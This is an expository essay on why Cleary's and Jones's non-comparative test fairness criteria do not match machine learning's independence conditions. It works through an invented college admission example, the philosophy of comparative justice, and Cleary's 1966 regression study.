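# Why non-comparative test fairness criteria do not map onto the independence conditions of machine learning

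## Test scores, outcomes and the three independence conditions

A test fairness criterion is a formal rule for judging whether a test, such as a college admission examination or an employer's aptitude test, is fair to people of a given race, sex or other protected group. Testing researchers in the United States wrote the first such rules in the 1960s and 1970s. In the 2010s the same problem was taken up in machine learning, where programs learn from past data to predict outcomes, and researchers there now sort most of their fairness rules under three conditions of statistical independence. Many of the older rules fit under one of these conditions, but the criteria that T. Anne Cleary and Marshall B. Jones wrote for judging a test one group at a time do not, or do so only with extra assumptions. The example of an invented college introduces the notation needed to show why.

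### A college and its admission test

Suppose that a college gives an admission test to 200 applicants, admits them all, and records their grades a year later. Real colleges see grades only for the students they admit, a problem that *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) discusses under the name "selective labels". Admitting everyone avoids this problem. To keep the arithmetic short, the test has only two possible scores, 40 and 60, and a student's first-year grade average is either 2.0 or 3.0.

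A is the protected attribute, and the college has two groups of 100 students each, A = a and A = b. R is the score. Y is the outcome the college wants to predict, here the first-year grade. Testing researchers usually call Y "the criterion", but "outcome" avoids confusion with fairness criteria.

| Group | Score R | Students with grade 2.0 | Students with grade 3.0 | Share with grade 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
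| a | 40 | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| a | 60 | 20 | 60 | 75% |
| b | 40 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| b | 60 | 5 | 15 | 75% |

A score of 60 is not a grade, so the college needs a rule for turning scores into forecasts. The usual rule is a regression line: the straight line, plotted over the scores, for which the squared gaps between the line and the actual outcomes add up to the smallest possible total. Students who scored 40 earned 2.25 on average, and students who scored 60 earned 2.75. With only two scores the line runs through both averages, and its equation is

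Ŷ = 1.25 + 0.025 R.

Ŷ, read "Y hat", is the predicted outcome, on the same scale as the grades. It rises by 0.025 with each extra point on the test. The college fitted one line to all 200 students, which is called a common regression line. It could also have fitted a separate line to each group. With the invented numbers in this table, the separate lines would be the same as the common one, but that is not true in general.

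The prediction error is the actual outcome minus the predicted one, Y − Ŷ. A student who scored 60 and earned 3.0 has an error of 3.0 − 2.75 = +0.25, an underprediction. A student who scored 60 and earned 2.0 has an error of −0.75, an overprediction. Least-squares fitting makes the errors add up to zero across the whole pool, but not necessarily within each group, so a common line can underpredict outcomes for group b and overpredict them for group a.

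In machine learning, the score R is often already the prediction Ŷ. A lender's model, for example, may output a number between 0 and 1 that is the forecast probability of repayment. An admission test score still has to be turned into a prediction, and this difference matters for criteria that concern Ŷ and not R.

### Independence, with and without a third variable

Two variables are independent (written with the symbol ⊥) when the distribution of the first is the same at every value of the second. Group and grade are not independent at this college. Of the 100 students in each group, 65 in group a earned a 3.0 and only 35 in group b did, so knowing a student's group helps predict the student's grade.

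Two variables are conditionally independent if they are independent among cases that share the same value of a third variable. Among students who scored 60, three quarters earned a 3.0 in both group a and group b. Among those who scored 40, one quarter did in each group. Once the score is known, the group adds no information about the grade. In symbols, A ⊥ Y | R, where the bar means "given". As the example shows, two variables can depend on each other overall and still be independent given a third.

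Two variables are independent only if the whole distribution of one is the same for every value of the other. Suppose everyone in one seminar earns 2.5, while in another half the students earn 2.0 and half earn 3.0. The average grade is the same in both, but seminar and grade are not independent, because only the second seminar has students who earn 3.0. A criterion that requires equal averages is therefore weaker than one that requires independence.

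### Demographic parity, separation and sufficiency

Three independence conditions describe how group membership (A) can relate to the score (R) and the outcome (Y). Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, still classify group fairness metrics by these three conditions, with one extra heading for accuracy.

Demographic parity (A ⊥ R) requires the score to have the same distribution in every group. The college's test violates this condition, since 80 of the 100 students in group a scored 60, compared with 20 of the 100 in group b.

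Separation (A ⊥ R | Y) requires that, among people with the same outcome, the score has the same distribution in every group. The test fails this too. Among students who later earned a 3.0, 92% of group a (60 of 65) had scored 60, compared with 43% of group b (15 of 35). If the college had admitted only students who scored 60, it would have rejected 8% of group a's 3.0 students and 57% of group b's. When the outcome has two values, separation means that the groups have equal error rates wherever the college sets its cut-off.

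Sufficiency (A ⊥ Y | R) means that among people with the same score, the outcome has the same distribution in every group. The college's test satisfies this condition, as the last column of the table shows. Smola and Smola (2026) explain the condition in *The Pokémon Theorem* as a score meaning the same in both groups.

The names of these conditions vary from author to author. Mitchell and colleagues complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", and the terminology is still inconsistent. Many writers call demographic parity "independence", which leaves no word for the family, so in this report "the independence conditions" means all three. Separation is also called "equalized odds" and "error rate parity".

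All three conditions compare groups. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, describes them as attempts to equalise particular statistical properties across groups fixed in advance. The standard way of testing them on real data also compares groups. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024), a study of Danish college admissions, tests a model that predicts graduation against each condition, and every test needs data on more than one group. For demographic parity, the null hypothesis is that two groups have equal rates of predicted graduation. For separation, the null hypothesis is that these rates are equal among those who graduated and, separately, among those who did not. For sufficiency, the study sorts the scores into five bins and compares the groups within each bin; a significant difference in any bin counts as failure.

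A score that meets one condition usually breaks the other two. Smola and Smola prove that when the outcome is binary and the favourable outcome occurs at different rates in the groups, only a useless or perfect score can satisfy two of the conditions at once. The college's figures illustrate the reasons.

No test could satisfy both sufficiency and demographic parity for these students. Under sufficiency, students with the same score would have the same chance of a 3.0 in either group. Under demographic parity, both groups would have the same mix of scores. If both conditions held, the two groups would have the same share of 3.0 grades, but the shares are 65% and 35%.

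Demographic parity and separation are nearly as hard to satisfy together. The score distribution in each group is a weighted average of the distributions for its 3.0 students and its 2.0 students. Separation makes each of these two distributions the same across groups, but 3.0 students make up 65 percent of group a and only 35 percent of group b. The overall distributions can therefore match only if 3.0 and 2.0 students have the same score distribution, in which case the score carries no information about grades. Grazioso and colleagues show that this conflict can disappear, under very specific conditions, when the outcome has more than two values.

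For separation with sufficiency, write f for the chance of a 3.0 at a given score, which sufficiency makes the same in both groups. Averaged over a whole group, f must equal that group's share of 3.0 grades. Separation means that f has one average, m₁, among the 3.0 students of either group and another, m₀, among the 2.0 students. So

0.65 = 0.65 m₁ + 0.35 m₀ and 0.35 = 0.35 m₁ + 0.65 m₀.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.30 = 0.30 (m₁ − m₀), so m₁ − m₀ = 1. Since a chance must lie between 0 and 1, m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which means the score predicts every grade without error.

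A dispute over this conflict did much to start the modern literature. In 2016, as Smola and Smola recount, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, answered that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. ProPublica had identified a failure of separation, while Northpointe was appealing to sufficiency. Both could be right about the numbers because the two groups had different overall rates of reoffending.

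### The testing researchers and the survey of their work

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the older debate about test fairness to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI of the Act barred discrimination by race, color or national origin in institutions that receive federal money, including universities. Title VII barred employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. But the Act still allowed tests. According to FindLaw's summary of *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a power plant that required a diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests, section 703(h) authorises any professionally developed ability test "not designed, intended, or used to discriminate". That left the problem of how to tell, from scores and outcomes, whether a test discriminated.

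Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a group if predictions made from it are consistently wrong for that group's members, and checked the Scholastic Aptitude Test against grades at three integrated colleges. In the same year Robert Guion wrote that unfair discrimination in employment occurs when people with equal chances of succeeding at a job have unequal chances of being hired. There was also political pressure, and in 1969 the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests. In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* gave a whole issue to test fairness, but after that, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on quantitative definitions nearly stopped. Nancy Cole, who had proposed her own criterion in 1973, observed in 2001 that the research had produced no agreed method for deciding whether a test was fair.

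Machine learning researchers then arrived at several of the same formulas. *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (Cheng, 2026) compares the testing and machine learning literatures, and Suk's paper is a commentary on that comparison. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise the puzzle about Cleary and Jones in their survey. They treat a test as a simple kind of model. Its questions correspond to a model's input features, and its score is typically a sum, perhaps weighted, of the marks on each question. This lets them compare the mathematics directly, using A, R and Y as above and D for a yes-or-no decision based on the score, such as admission.

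Their table of early definitions has sixteen entries, which they divide into four categories.

Individual criteria refer only to individuals, and Guion's is the only example. The six subgroup parity criteria require some value to be equal across groups. Cole's, for example, requires that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection whatever their group. The five correlation criteria all come from a 1971 paper by Richard Darlington and concern the correlation between the protected attribute and the score. The simplest requires that correlation to be zero. The remaining four criteria are non-comparative, which the survey defines as meaning that the criterion for each group "does not reference other subgroups". One is Cleary's, and the other three, published by Jones in 1973, concern a group's average prediction and its share of the top-ranked candidates.

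Hutchinson and Mitchell next look for a machine learning counterpart to each entry, and find exact or close matches for some. Cole's criterion is separation applied only to successful people, and machine learning researchers introduced the same criterion in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". Darlington's zero correlation is a weaker form of demographic parity, since variables can be uncorrelated without being independent. But Hutchinson and Mitchell report that the non-comparative criteria "do not map onto any of the independence conditions used in ML fairness".

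The survey found no match for the non-comparative criteria among known definitions, but it does not prove that a match is impossible. It also found no match for Robert Thorndike's 1971 criterion, which compares groups by the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed. So the absence of a match is not enough to show that the non-comparative form is the cause.

The survey's own table of correspondences also makes the sentence harder to interpret. In the column for machine learning equivalents, all three of Jones's criteria have a dash, as the sentence would lead one to expect. Cleary's has "sufficiency", provided that her criterion holds for all groups and that score and outcome follow a bivariate Gaussian distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Cleary's criterion therefore has no equivalent according to the text, but a conditional one according to the table. The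 two are compatible if the text refers to the criterion as applied to a single group and the table to the criterion as applied to every group, but Hutchinson and Mitchell do not state this distinction.

Section 3.1 of the survey also contains a slip. The first item in its list of equivalences, on a pair of requirements from Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick's 1976 article, gives "sufficiency" as one of the modern names for A ⊥ D | Y. That formula is separation, stated for the decision D instead of the score R. The next item correctly gives sufficiency as A ⊥ Y | D, and the later table lists the first pair under separation.

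## What makes a fairness criterion comparative or non-comparative

Hutchinson and Mitchell define a non-comparative criterion by its wording, as one that for a given group "does not reference other subgroups". But a criterion can depend on other groups without naming them. For example, a rule that group a's selection rate must equal the rate for the whole applicant pool depends on the other groups because the pool includes them. Checking how the verdict responds to changes in the data is therefore safer than relying on the wording.

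### The fixed-group test

A fairness criterion is comparative if a change in one group can alter its verdict on another, even though nothing about that other group has changed. For example, the verdict might change because members of the first group score higher or earn lower grades, or because that group doubles in size or disappears. A criterion is non-comparative if no such change can alter the verdict. Its verdict on group a then depends only on the joint distribution of the score R, predicted outcome Ŷ and actual outcome Y within group a.

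The first criterion, equal selection rates, is comparative, and one case is enough to show this. If the college from the earlier example admits only applicants who scored 60, it takes 80 of the 100 applicants in group a and 20 of the 100 in group b, so the criterion fails. If another 60 members of group b had scored 60, both rates would be 80% and the criterion would hold, although nothing about any applicant in group a would be different.

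Whether a group has zero average error, by contrast, depends only on that group's own predictions and outcomes. The college's common regression line predicts an average grade of 2.65 for group a, and the group's actual average is also 2.65, so its average error is zero. If every student in group b had earned half a grade point more, the predictions for group b would be too low by 0.5 on average, but group a's average error would still be zero.

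The predictions must be among the things held fixed for this to work. If the college refitted its common line to group b's improved grades, the line would rise and would now overpredict group a by 0.16 on average. The verdict on group a would change, but only because the college had made new predictions about group a. Holding the predictions fixed separates the criterion from the method of prediction, which may well use everyone's data.

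Hutchinson and Mitchell's table of early criteria has a column whose wording fits the fixed-group test. For each parity criterion, they ask whether the use of a test is fair "with respect to A", meaning the protected attribute as a whole. For the criteria they classify as non-comparative, they ask whether the test, or its use, is fair "to subgroup a". The fixed-group test gives this difference in wording a definite meaning, but each of the four criteria they label non-comparative still has to pass that test.

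A non-comparative criterion stays non-comparative when a college applies it to every group. Zero average error in group a and zero average error in group b are two separate requirements, one for each group. Requiring the same average error in both groups is comparative because it concerns the relation between them, and a college could satisfy it by underpredicting everyone by half a grade point. Zero average error in every group implies equal average error across groups, but not the reverse.

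### Feinberg on what a person is due

Philosophers also distinguish comparative from non-comparative, but they apply the distinction to justice rather than test fairness. Joel Feinberg set it out in "Noncomparative Justice" (1974), published a year after Jones's criteria. According to Wang and Liu (2019), in *比较性还是内在性* ("Comparative or Intrinsic"), Feinberg was dissatisfied with the traditional division of justice into distribution, punishment and exchange, because the three overlap in practice. He returned to the old idea that justice means giving people their due, and sorted cases by what determines how much a person is due.

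The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry illustrates the distinction with a pie. Deciding how large a slice is rightfully John's is normally a matter of comparative justice, because we need to know how many other people have a claim to the pie and on what principle they should share it. But if someone has already promised John the whole pie, the promise alone determines what he can claim, so the case is non-comparative. Thomas (2012), in *Giving Each Person Her Due*, quotes Feinberg's formulation of the non-comparative case, in which information about other people may lead us to withhold what a person is due, but "no new data can upset our judgement about what is his due". This is very nearly the fixed-group test, applied to a person instead of a group.

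Comparative and non-comparative justice can conflict. In another example from the encyclopedia, several candidates deserve an academic honour about equally, but there are fewer honours than candidates. Honouring only some is comparatively unjust, but avoiding that injustice by honouring none gives every candidate less than they deserve.

A moral concept is not always wholly comparative or wholly non-comparative. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that desert depends only on facts about the deserving person, but Thomas Hurka argues in *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014) that it has comparative aspects too. For instance, a student may deserve a prize for being the best in a graduating class, which depends on how the other students did. So one has to look at what a particular principle of desert or fairness depends on, because asking whether the concept is comparative in the abstract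 does not help much.

Feinberg's distinction has the same logical form as the one in the testing literature, but his concerns what a person is due, which is a moral standard. The testing criteria concern whether predictions about a group are accurate, judged against whatever outcome the college records. A prediction can meet one standard and fail the other. If instructors mark group b's work unfairly low, a test that correctly predicts those marks has zero average error for group b, even though the students do not get the grades they deserve. Conversely, a researcher who underpredicts a group's grades but never uses or shares the forecasts has made a biased prediction without depriving anyone of anything.

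The unit also differs, since a non-comparative complaint in Feinberg's sense belongs to an individual, while average error describes a group. Five students in group a scored 40 and later earned a 3.0, 0.75 more than the common line predicted. A college that required a score of 60 would have rejected all five. Each could complain of not getting the place he or she merited, and an average error of zero in group a would not answer that complaint.

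Machine learning researchers who borrow the philosophical distinction usually keep the individual person as the unit of analysis. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, use the example of a music school choosing violinists. Their comparative question is how the decision on one applicant, or one demographic group, compares with the decisions on others, and their non-comparative question is whether the decision on an applicant respects that person's ability to succeed in the programme. The non-comparative question is closer to the testing criteria than a promise about a pie is, because an admission test is supposed to predict ability to succeed, but it still concerns a decision about one person, not a group's average error.

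### Treating similar people similarly

Individual fairness is a comparative criterion, although its name can suggest otherwise. It says that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the principle to machine learning in 2012. Suppose a college admits one of two applicants with identical files and rejects the other. The rejected applicant has a complaint under this principle. If the college then rejects the admitted applicant too, the complaint disappears, although the file and the decision of the applicant who had the complaint are unchanged. The comparison is between individuals and need not involve groups.

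The same is true of Guion's criterion, which Hutchinson and Mitchell treat as a special case of individual fairness. They were therefore right to separate it from the non-comparative criteria.

### The judge who denies everyone parole

A decision-maker who treats everybody alike automatically satisfies individual fairness, however bad the treatment is. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) build a general criticism of the field on cases like this. They start from a debate about method in political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and count each departure from it as an injustice. Critics object, among other things, that anything missing from the description will go unnoticed. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that work on algorithmic fairness is ideal theory on a small scale, because researchers choose an ideal, usually some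 kind of parity between protected groups, and measure the distance from it. Drawing on Feinberg, they observe that "virtually all" of these ideals are comparative and conclude that the resulting metrics miss non-comparative injustice.

Their example is a judge who denies parole to all defendants regardless of the details of their cases. No defendant fares worse than another, but the defendants still have a grievance because the judge ignored the legally relevant facts, infringed their right to due process and, in at least some cases, left them with disproportionate punishment.

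The independence conditions confirm this. The judge's decision never varies, so it is independent of the defendant's group, both overall and among defendants with the same outcome. Demographic parity and separation therefore hold. Sufficiency then requires only that the groups have equal overall rates of reoffending, so whether the judge satisfies it does not depend on how harsh the decisions were.

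The denials would violate a non-comparative accuracy criterion if we read each one as a forecast that the defendant will reoffend. The forecasts are too high for any group in which some members would not have reoffended, so the average error is not zero. But this inaccuracy is not quite the wrong that Fazelpour and Lipton describe. A judge who abolished hearings and relied on an accurate forecasting program could have zero average error in every group and still violate due process in every case. Their example shows that comparative criteria are not enough, but it does not show that adding a criterion like Cleary's would be.

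They are right to say "virtually all" rather than "all", since calibration within groups, a familiar machine learning condition, passes the fixed-group test. Fazelpour and Lipton also object that fairness metrics compare only protected groups listed in advance, which is a problem even where comparison is the right approach. If an employer marks people down for their height or weight in a job where neither matters, the standard metrics do not detect it.

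### An auditor's judgement as the standard

If non-comparative justice means giving people what they merit, a formal version needs some way of saying what that is. Telukunta and Nadendla (2021), in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*, leave it to a human auditor. Let x stand for what is known about a person, f(x) for the outcome the auditor thinks right, g(x) for the outcome the system produces, and d for a measure of distance between outcomes. The system is ε-noncomparatively fair with respect to the auditor if

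d(g(x), f(x)) < ε for every x.

On a risk scale from 1 to 10 with ε = 2, the system's score for each defendant must differ from the auditor's by less than two points. This condition doesn't depend on any other defendant's score, so the definition passes the fixed-group test for each person individually.

Telukunta and Nadendla then prove that a system close to a comparatively fair auditor is itself comparatively fair, within a margin. Say that the auditor gives any two sufficiently similar people outcomes no more than δ apart. By the triangle inequality,

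d(g(x₁), g(x₂)) ≤ d(g(x₁), f(x₁)) + d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) + d(f(x₂), g(x₂)) < δ + 2ε.

So the system also treats similar people similarly, but with a looser tolerance. If δ = 1 and ε = 2, for example, two similar defendants may receive scores almost five points apart on a ten-point scale.

The results for groups have the same structure. If the auditor's outcome rates differ between groups by at most δ, the system's rates differ by at most δ + 2Mε. This bound also assumes Lipschitz continuity, which here means that a change of less than ε in the decision rule shifts any group's outcome probabilities by less than Mε. Telukunta and Nadendla state parallel results for equality of opportunity and for what they call calibration, meaning that positive predictions are correct equally often in each group.

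The proofs assume that the auditor already satisfies the comparative notion in question, and that the auditor and the system measure distance in the same way. The system's comparative fairness therefore depends on the auditor's and does not follow from the non-comparative definition alone. For yes-or-no decisions, the distance between two decisions is either 0 or 1, so the system must agree with the auditor about everybody if ε is 1 or less, and any system satisfies the definition if ε is greater than 1.

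Telukunta and Nadendla's experiments on COMPAS, German credit and US census income data add little support for the theorem. The theorem concerns absolute differences between groups, but the experiments use signed ones, and some of the upper bounds are negative. For sex in the COMPAS data, they compare a parity gap of −0.13 with an upper bound of −0.29, but an absolute gap cannot be less than a negative number.

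They also claim that the converse holds for individual fairness, but in 2021 they prove only that a system close to an unfair auditor inherits the unfairness, less a margin of 2ε. The converse would be that an individually fair system must be close to a fair auditor, and Fazelpour and Lipton's judge is a counterexample. Suppose an auditor treats similar defendants alike and would release some of them. The judge also treats similar defendants alike, by denying parole to all, but disagrees with the auditor about every defendant the auditor would release.

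*On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2020), an earlier version of the work, contained the stronger proposition. Its proof assumed that if a system fails the non-comparative definition, its distance from the auditor is unbounded for someone, but a distance of ε is enough to fail the definition. The 2021 paper drops the proposition, although its example about bank loans still contains a sentence to the same effect.

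### Whether fairness is comparative by nature

On John Broome's theory in "Fairness" (1990), the judge may be harsh, and even unjust, but is not unfair. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives a careful account of the theory. Some reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person, and Broome calls these reasons claims. Claims should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Only the second requirement belongs to fairness, which is "a matter of how one candidate is treated relative to others". If several people have equal claims and none of them gets anything, they have been treated with perfect fairness, though Broome does not think this makes it right to give them nothing. A doctor who can save either one patient or two others should certainly save someone, and in doing so puts the benefit of treatment ahead of fairness.

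Broome's main argument is that the theory explains lotteries. When two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, drawing lots seems fair. According to the theory, this is because people with equal claims at least get equal chances.

The theory raises a serious objection to non-comparative criteria for test fairness. If a test is wrong about group b, the test is defective, but group b has grounds to complain of unfairness only if the test is less wrong about someone else. Zero average error would then be a standard of accuracy, and it would be a mistake to list it as a fairness criterion.

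Several philosophers reject the premise that fairness is purely comparative. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, argues that Broome is wrong to restrict fairness to relative satisfaction and to hold that fairness does not itself require anyone's claim to be met. *To Be Fair: Claims Have Amounts and Strengths* lists Brad Hooker, Hugh Lazenby and Benjamin Curtis, alongside Saunders, as philosophers who want a place for non-comparative fairness, for different reasons. *How to Be Absolutely Fair, Part I: The Fairness Formula* (2024) sets "absolute" fairness beside the comparative kind. Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, finds several problems in Broome's theory but still defends the comparative view that fairness requires proportional satisfaction.

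Thomas gives an example of non-comparative fairness in which a rescuer can save either one person or five others. Each of the six has a claim to rescue that does not depend on who else is in danger, and Thomas argues that saving the five merely because they form a group discriminates against the one for an irrelevant reason. I doubt that this settles the matter, because Thomas also says that discrimination requires a comparison class, here the six people in danger. The charge of discrimination is therefore comparative, even if the claim to rescue is not.

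A better reply starts from Broome's own two requirements. Suppose applicants have a claim to be judged on predictions that are not systematically wrong about people like them. Broome's theory allows this, because it leaves the sources of claims open. He would then agree that the claim ought to be met, and would deny only that meeting it is a matter of fairness. The remaining disagreement is about whether to classify the requirement as one of fairness, and the college has the same reason to comply either way.

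The zero average error criterion rules out error that leans in one direction for a particular group, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by bias than to inaccuracy. A test can be very inaccurate and still meet the criterion if its errors within the group cancel out. At the college, individual predictions miss by as much as 0.75 of a grade point, but both groups have an average error of zero.

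How much the objection matters in practice depends on how the college uses its predictions. Suppose it has 100 places and admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades, who are the 80 members of group a and the 20 members of group b who scored 60. If every prediction were 0.6 too low, the ranking would not change and the same 100 people would be admitted. Zero average error would fail for both groups, although nobody had lost a place. If only group b's predictions were 0.6 too low, its 20 successful applicants would fall below the 20 members of group a who scored 40, and the college would admit all of group a and none of group b. Broome's view is therefore the natural one when people compete for a fixed number of places, because they lose places when the errors differ between groups.

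Suppose instead that the college admits anyone with a predicted grade of at least 2.5. If the predictions are correct, it admits the same 100 people. If every prediction is 0.6 too low, it admits nobody and rejects 75 applicants who scored 60 and would have earned a 3.0. The average error is the same in both groups, so the college satisfies a criterion of equal error, just as the judge satisfies demographic parity.

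## Cleary's criterion: prediction errors for one group

Cleary's 1966 report defines a test as biased for a subgroup if, when someone uses it to predict the outcome it was designed to predict, "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup". This wording refers only to the subgroup. In the passage that Hutchinson and Mitchell quote, Cleary then restates the condition, calling the test biased if the outcome predicted "from the common regression line" is consistently too high or too low for the subgroup. Because the common line is based on data from every group, the definition may involve the other groups too.

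Overprediction and underprediction both count as bias. Cleary added that the word "unfair" might be apt particularly when the prediction is too low.

The definition replaced an explicitly comparative one. In an earlier paper, Cleary and Hilton looked for bias in individual questions of the Preliminary Scholastic Aptitude Test, a practice version of the college admission test. They called a question biased for a group if the gap between that group's average on the question and other groups' averages was wider or narrower than expected from the rest of the test. They found no such questions and concluded that any discrimination would lie mostly in the test as a whole. Cleary therefore needed a definition for whole tests, and chose one based on how well the test predicts college grades.

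### Errors on average and errors at every score

The word "consistent" leaves room for two requirements. Writing E for an average, zero average error means

E(Y − Ŷ | A = a) = 0,

so that the predictions for group a are right on average, taking all its members together. This is the condition that Jones later called mean-fairness. Zero error at every score means

E(Y − Ŷ | R = r, A = a) = 0 for every score r that members of group a receive,

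so that the predictions are right on average among group a's low scorers, among its high scorers, and at each score in between. A group's average error is a weighted average of its errors at the separate scores. If those are all zero, the average is zero too, but errors of opposite sign at different scores can also produce an average of zero.

A new set of 200 applicants to the invented college illustrates this. In each group, 50 applicants score 40 and 50 score 60. The common line happens to be the same as before, Ŷ = 1.25 + 0.025 R.

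| Group | Score R | Average grade | Predicted grade | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40 | 2.40 | 2.25 | +0.15 |
| a | 60 | 2.60 | 2.75 | −0.15 |
| b | 40 | 2.10 | 2.25 | −0.15 |
| b | 60 | 2.90 | 2.75 | +0.15 |

Separate lines would be 2.00 + 0.010 R for group a and 0.50 + 0.040 R for group b. They cross at a score of 50, where both give a grade of 2.5. The average error is zero in each group, so an analyst who looked only at the group averages would not see that the common line is wrong for both groups at both scores. If the college admits only people who scored 60, the students it admits from group b will on average do better than predicted, and those from group a will do worse.

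Whether a group's average error is zero also depends on how its scores are spread. Suppose that 80 members of group a had scored 60 and only 20 had scored 40, with the same average grade at each score, and that the college kept the same prediction line. Group a's average error would be (20 × 0.15 − 80 × 0.15)/100 = −0.09. The test would then fail the criterion for group a, although its predictions would be just as accurate at each score as before.

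Cleary's phrase "consistently too high or too low" could support a third interpretation, on which a test is biased only if the errors have the same sign all along the line. The crossing lines would then not count as bias. But the report's statement of purpose better fits the interpretation that requires zero error at every score. Cleary wrote there that a test cannot be biased in its predictive validity if the regression of the outcome on the test is the same for different groups. When the groups' lines coincide, the common line is the same as each group's own line, so it is as accurate for each group, at each score, as a straight line can be.

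A group can fail the stricter requirement even if it is the only group in the college. If grades climb steeply at low scores and level off at high ones, a straight line will mispredict grades at some scores, and the remedy is to fit a curve.

### Cleary's study of three colleges

When Cleary's report appeared, most of the evidence on Black students and the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) consisted of correlations from Black colleges. The test seemed to correlate with grades there at least as well as it typically did for white students. But a correlation measures how closely outcomes cluster around a group's own regression line, so two groups can have identical correlations even if one group's line lies half a grade point above the other's.

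The researchers Clark and Plotkin had made a contrary claim about integrated colleges in 1963. They followed Black students who had applied for aid to attend interracial colleges, and reported that these students did far better academically than their test scores indicated. If so, the SAT was underpredicting their performance. Cleary pointed to several weaknesses in the study. The records were incomplete, and the students with usable records were a highly selected group. Clark and Plotkin had also given grades from every college the same weight, although abler students may have gone to more selective colleges and earned lower grades there than they would have elsewhere. Cleary avoided this weighting problem by comparing Black and white students at the same college.

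Finding enough Black students was difficult. Administrators and faculty tended to overestimate how many they had, and some colleges turned out to have too few for an analysis. Most colleges also kept no record of race. At the first college, a state-supported institution in the east, two people independently classified students by race from their identification photographs, and a third judged the cases where they disagreed. If the judges could not agree, Cleary classified the student as white. Cleary then checked the results against a list of Black students from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. Five students classified as Black were not on the list, but their classification stayed the same after another look at the photographs. One student on the list had been classified as white and was reclassified.

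Judging race by appearance probably placed some members of each group in the other group's sample, which would tend to make the two groups' regression lines look more alike than they were.

At the first college, Cleary drew three samples: all the Black students, a group of white students matched to them on curriculum and class year, and a random sample of white students. Cleary used the matched sample because grading standards may differ between courses, so a difference between the lines could reflect students' choice of courses rather than the test. The second college was also in the east and had about 10,000 full-time students; 84 of the 148 Black students there were freshmen in liberal arts. Cleary included students' high school class rank where available, because colleges generally used it alongside the SAT.

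Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Cleary compared the groups' regression lines using analysis of covariance, which can test whether two lines have the same slope and, if they do, whether they also have the same height. Cleary found no significant differences between the lines at the two eastern colleges. At the third college, in the southwest, the differences were significant, and the common line overpredicted Black students' grades. Cleary concluded that the SAT was slightly biased in favour of Black students at that college, but warned against any general conclusion because three colleges could not represent the full range of colleges in the United States.

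"No significant difference" at two colleges is weak evidence that the lines were the same, because small samples can easily miss a real difference. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, make this criticism of four decades of later research on employment tests. They describe how researchers now usually apply Cleary's approach. With A coded as 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and e standing for whatever the equation leaves unexplained, researchers fit three equations to the same data:

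- one common line: Y = b₀ + b₁R + e
- parallel lines: Y = b₀ + b₁R + b₂A + e
- separate lines: Y = b₀ + b₁R + b₂A + b₃AR + e

If separate regression lines for each group explain significantly more of the variation in outcomes than one common line, the test is biased. Comparing the separate lines with parallel lines then shows whether the slopes differ, and comparing the parallel lines with the common line shows whether the heights differ.

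Studies have usually found that the slopes are the same and that any difference in height leads to overprediction for the minority group. Aguinis and colleagues argue that these studies could rarely have detected a difference in slope. Their main example is a 1999 study by Rotundo and Sackett, which used supervisors' ratings of 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers. The sample was very large by the standards of the field, and the study found no difference in slope. Aguinis and colleagues estimate that it had a 10% chance of detecting one. To raise the chance to the customary 80%, the study would have needed about 90,000 white and 32,000 Black workers, as well as more reliable ratings.

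Their estimate starts from the correlations that Rotundo and Sackett observed, 0.15 for white and 0.10 for Black workers, so it is low partly because the observed difference was small. But the general point still holds, and it matters most for zero error at every score, because crossing lines differ in slope and researchers are most likely to miss differences in slope.

### Why errors from a common line cancel out

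Write the common line as Ŷ = c + dR. Least-squares fitting chooses c and d to make the sum of squared errors,

Σ (Yᵢ − c − dRᵢ)²,

as small as possible, where i runs over everyone in the pool. At the minimum the derivative with respect to c must be zero:

−2 Σ (Yᵢ − c − dRᵢ) = 0.

Each term in the brackets is one person's prediction error, so the errors in the pool sum to zero. Now divide the pool into two groups of nₐ and n_b people, with average errors ēₐ and ē_b. Then

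nₐēₐ + n_bē_b = 0, and so ē_b = −(nₐ/n_b) ēₐ.

If the average error is not zero for one group, it must have the opposite sign for the other. Suppose a college has 100 students in group a and 900 in group b, and the common line overpredicts group a by 0.18 grade points on average. Group a's errors add up to −18 points. Group b's must then add up to +18, which is an average underprediction of 0.02 points across its 900 members.

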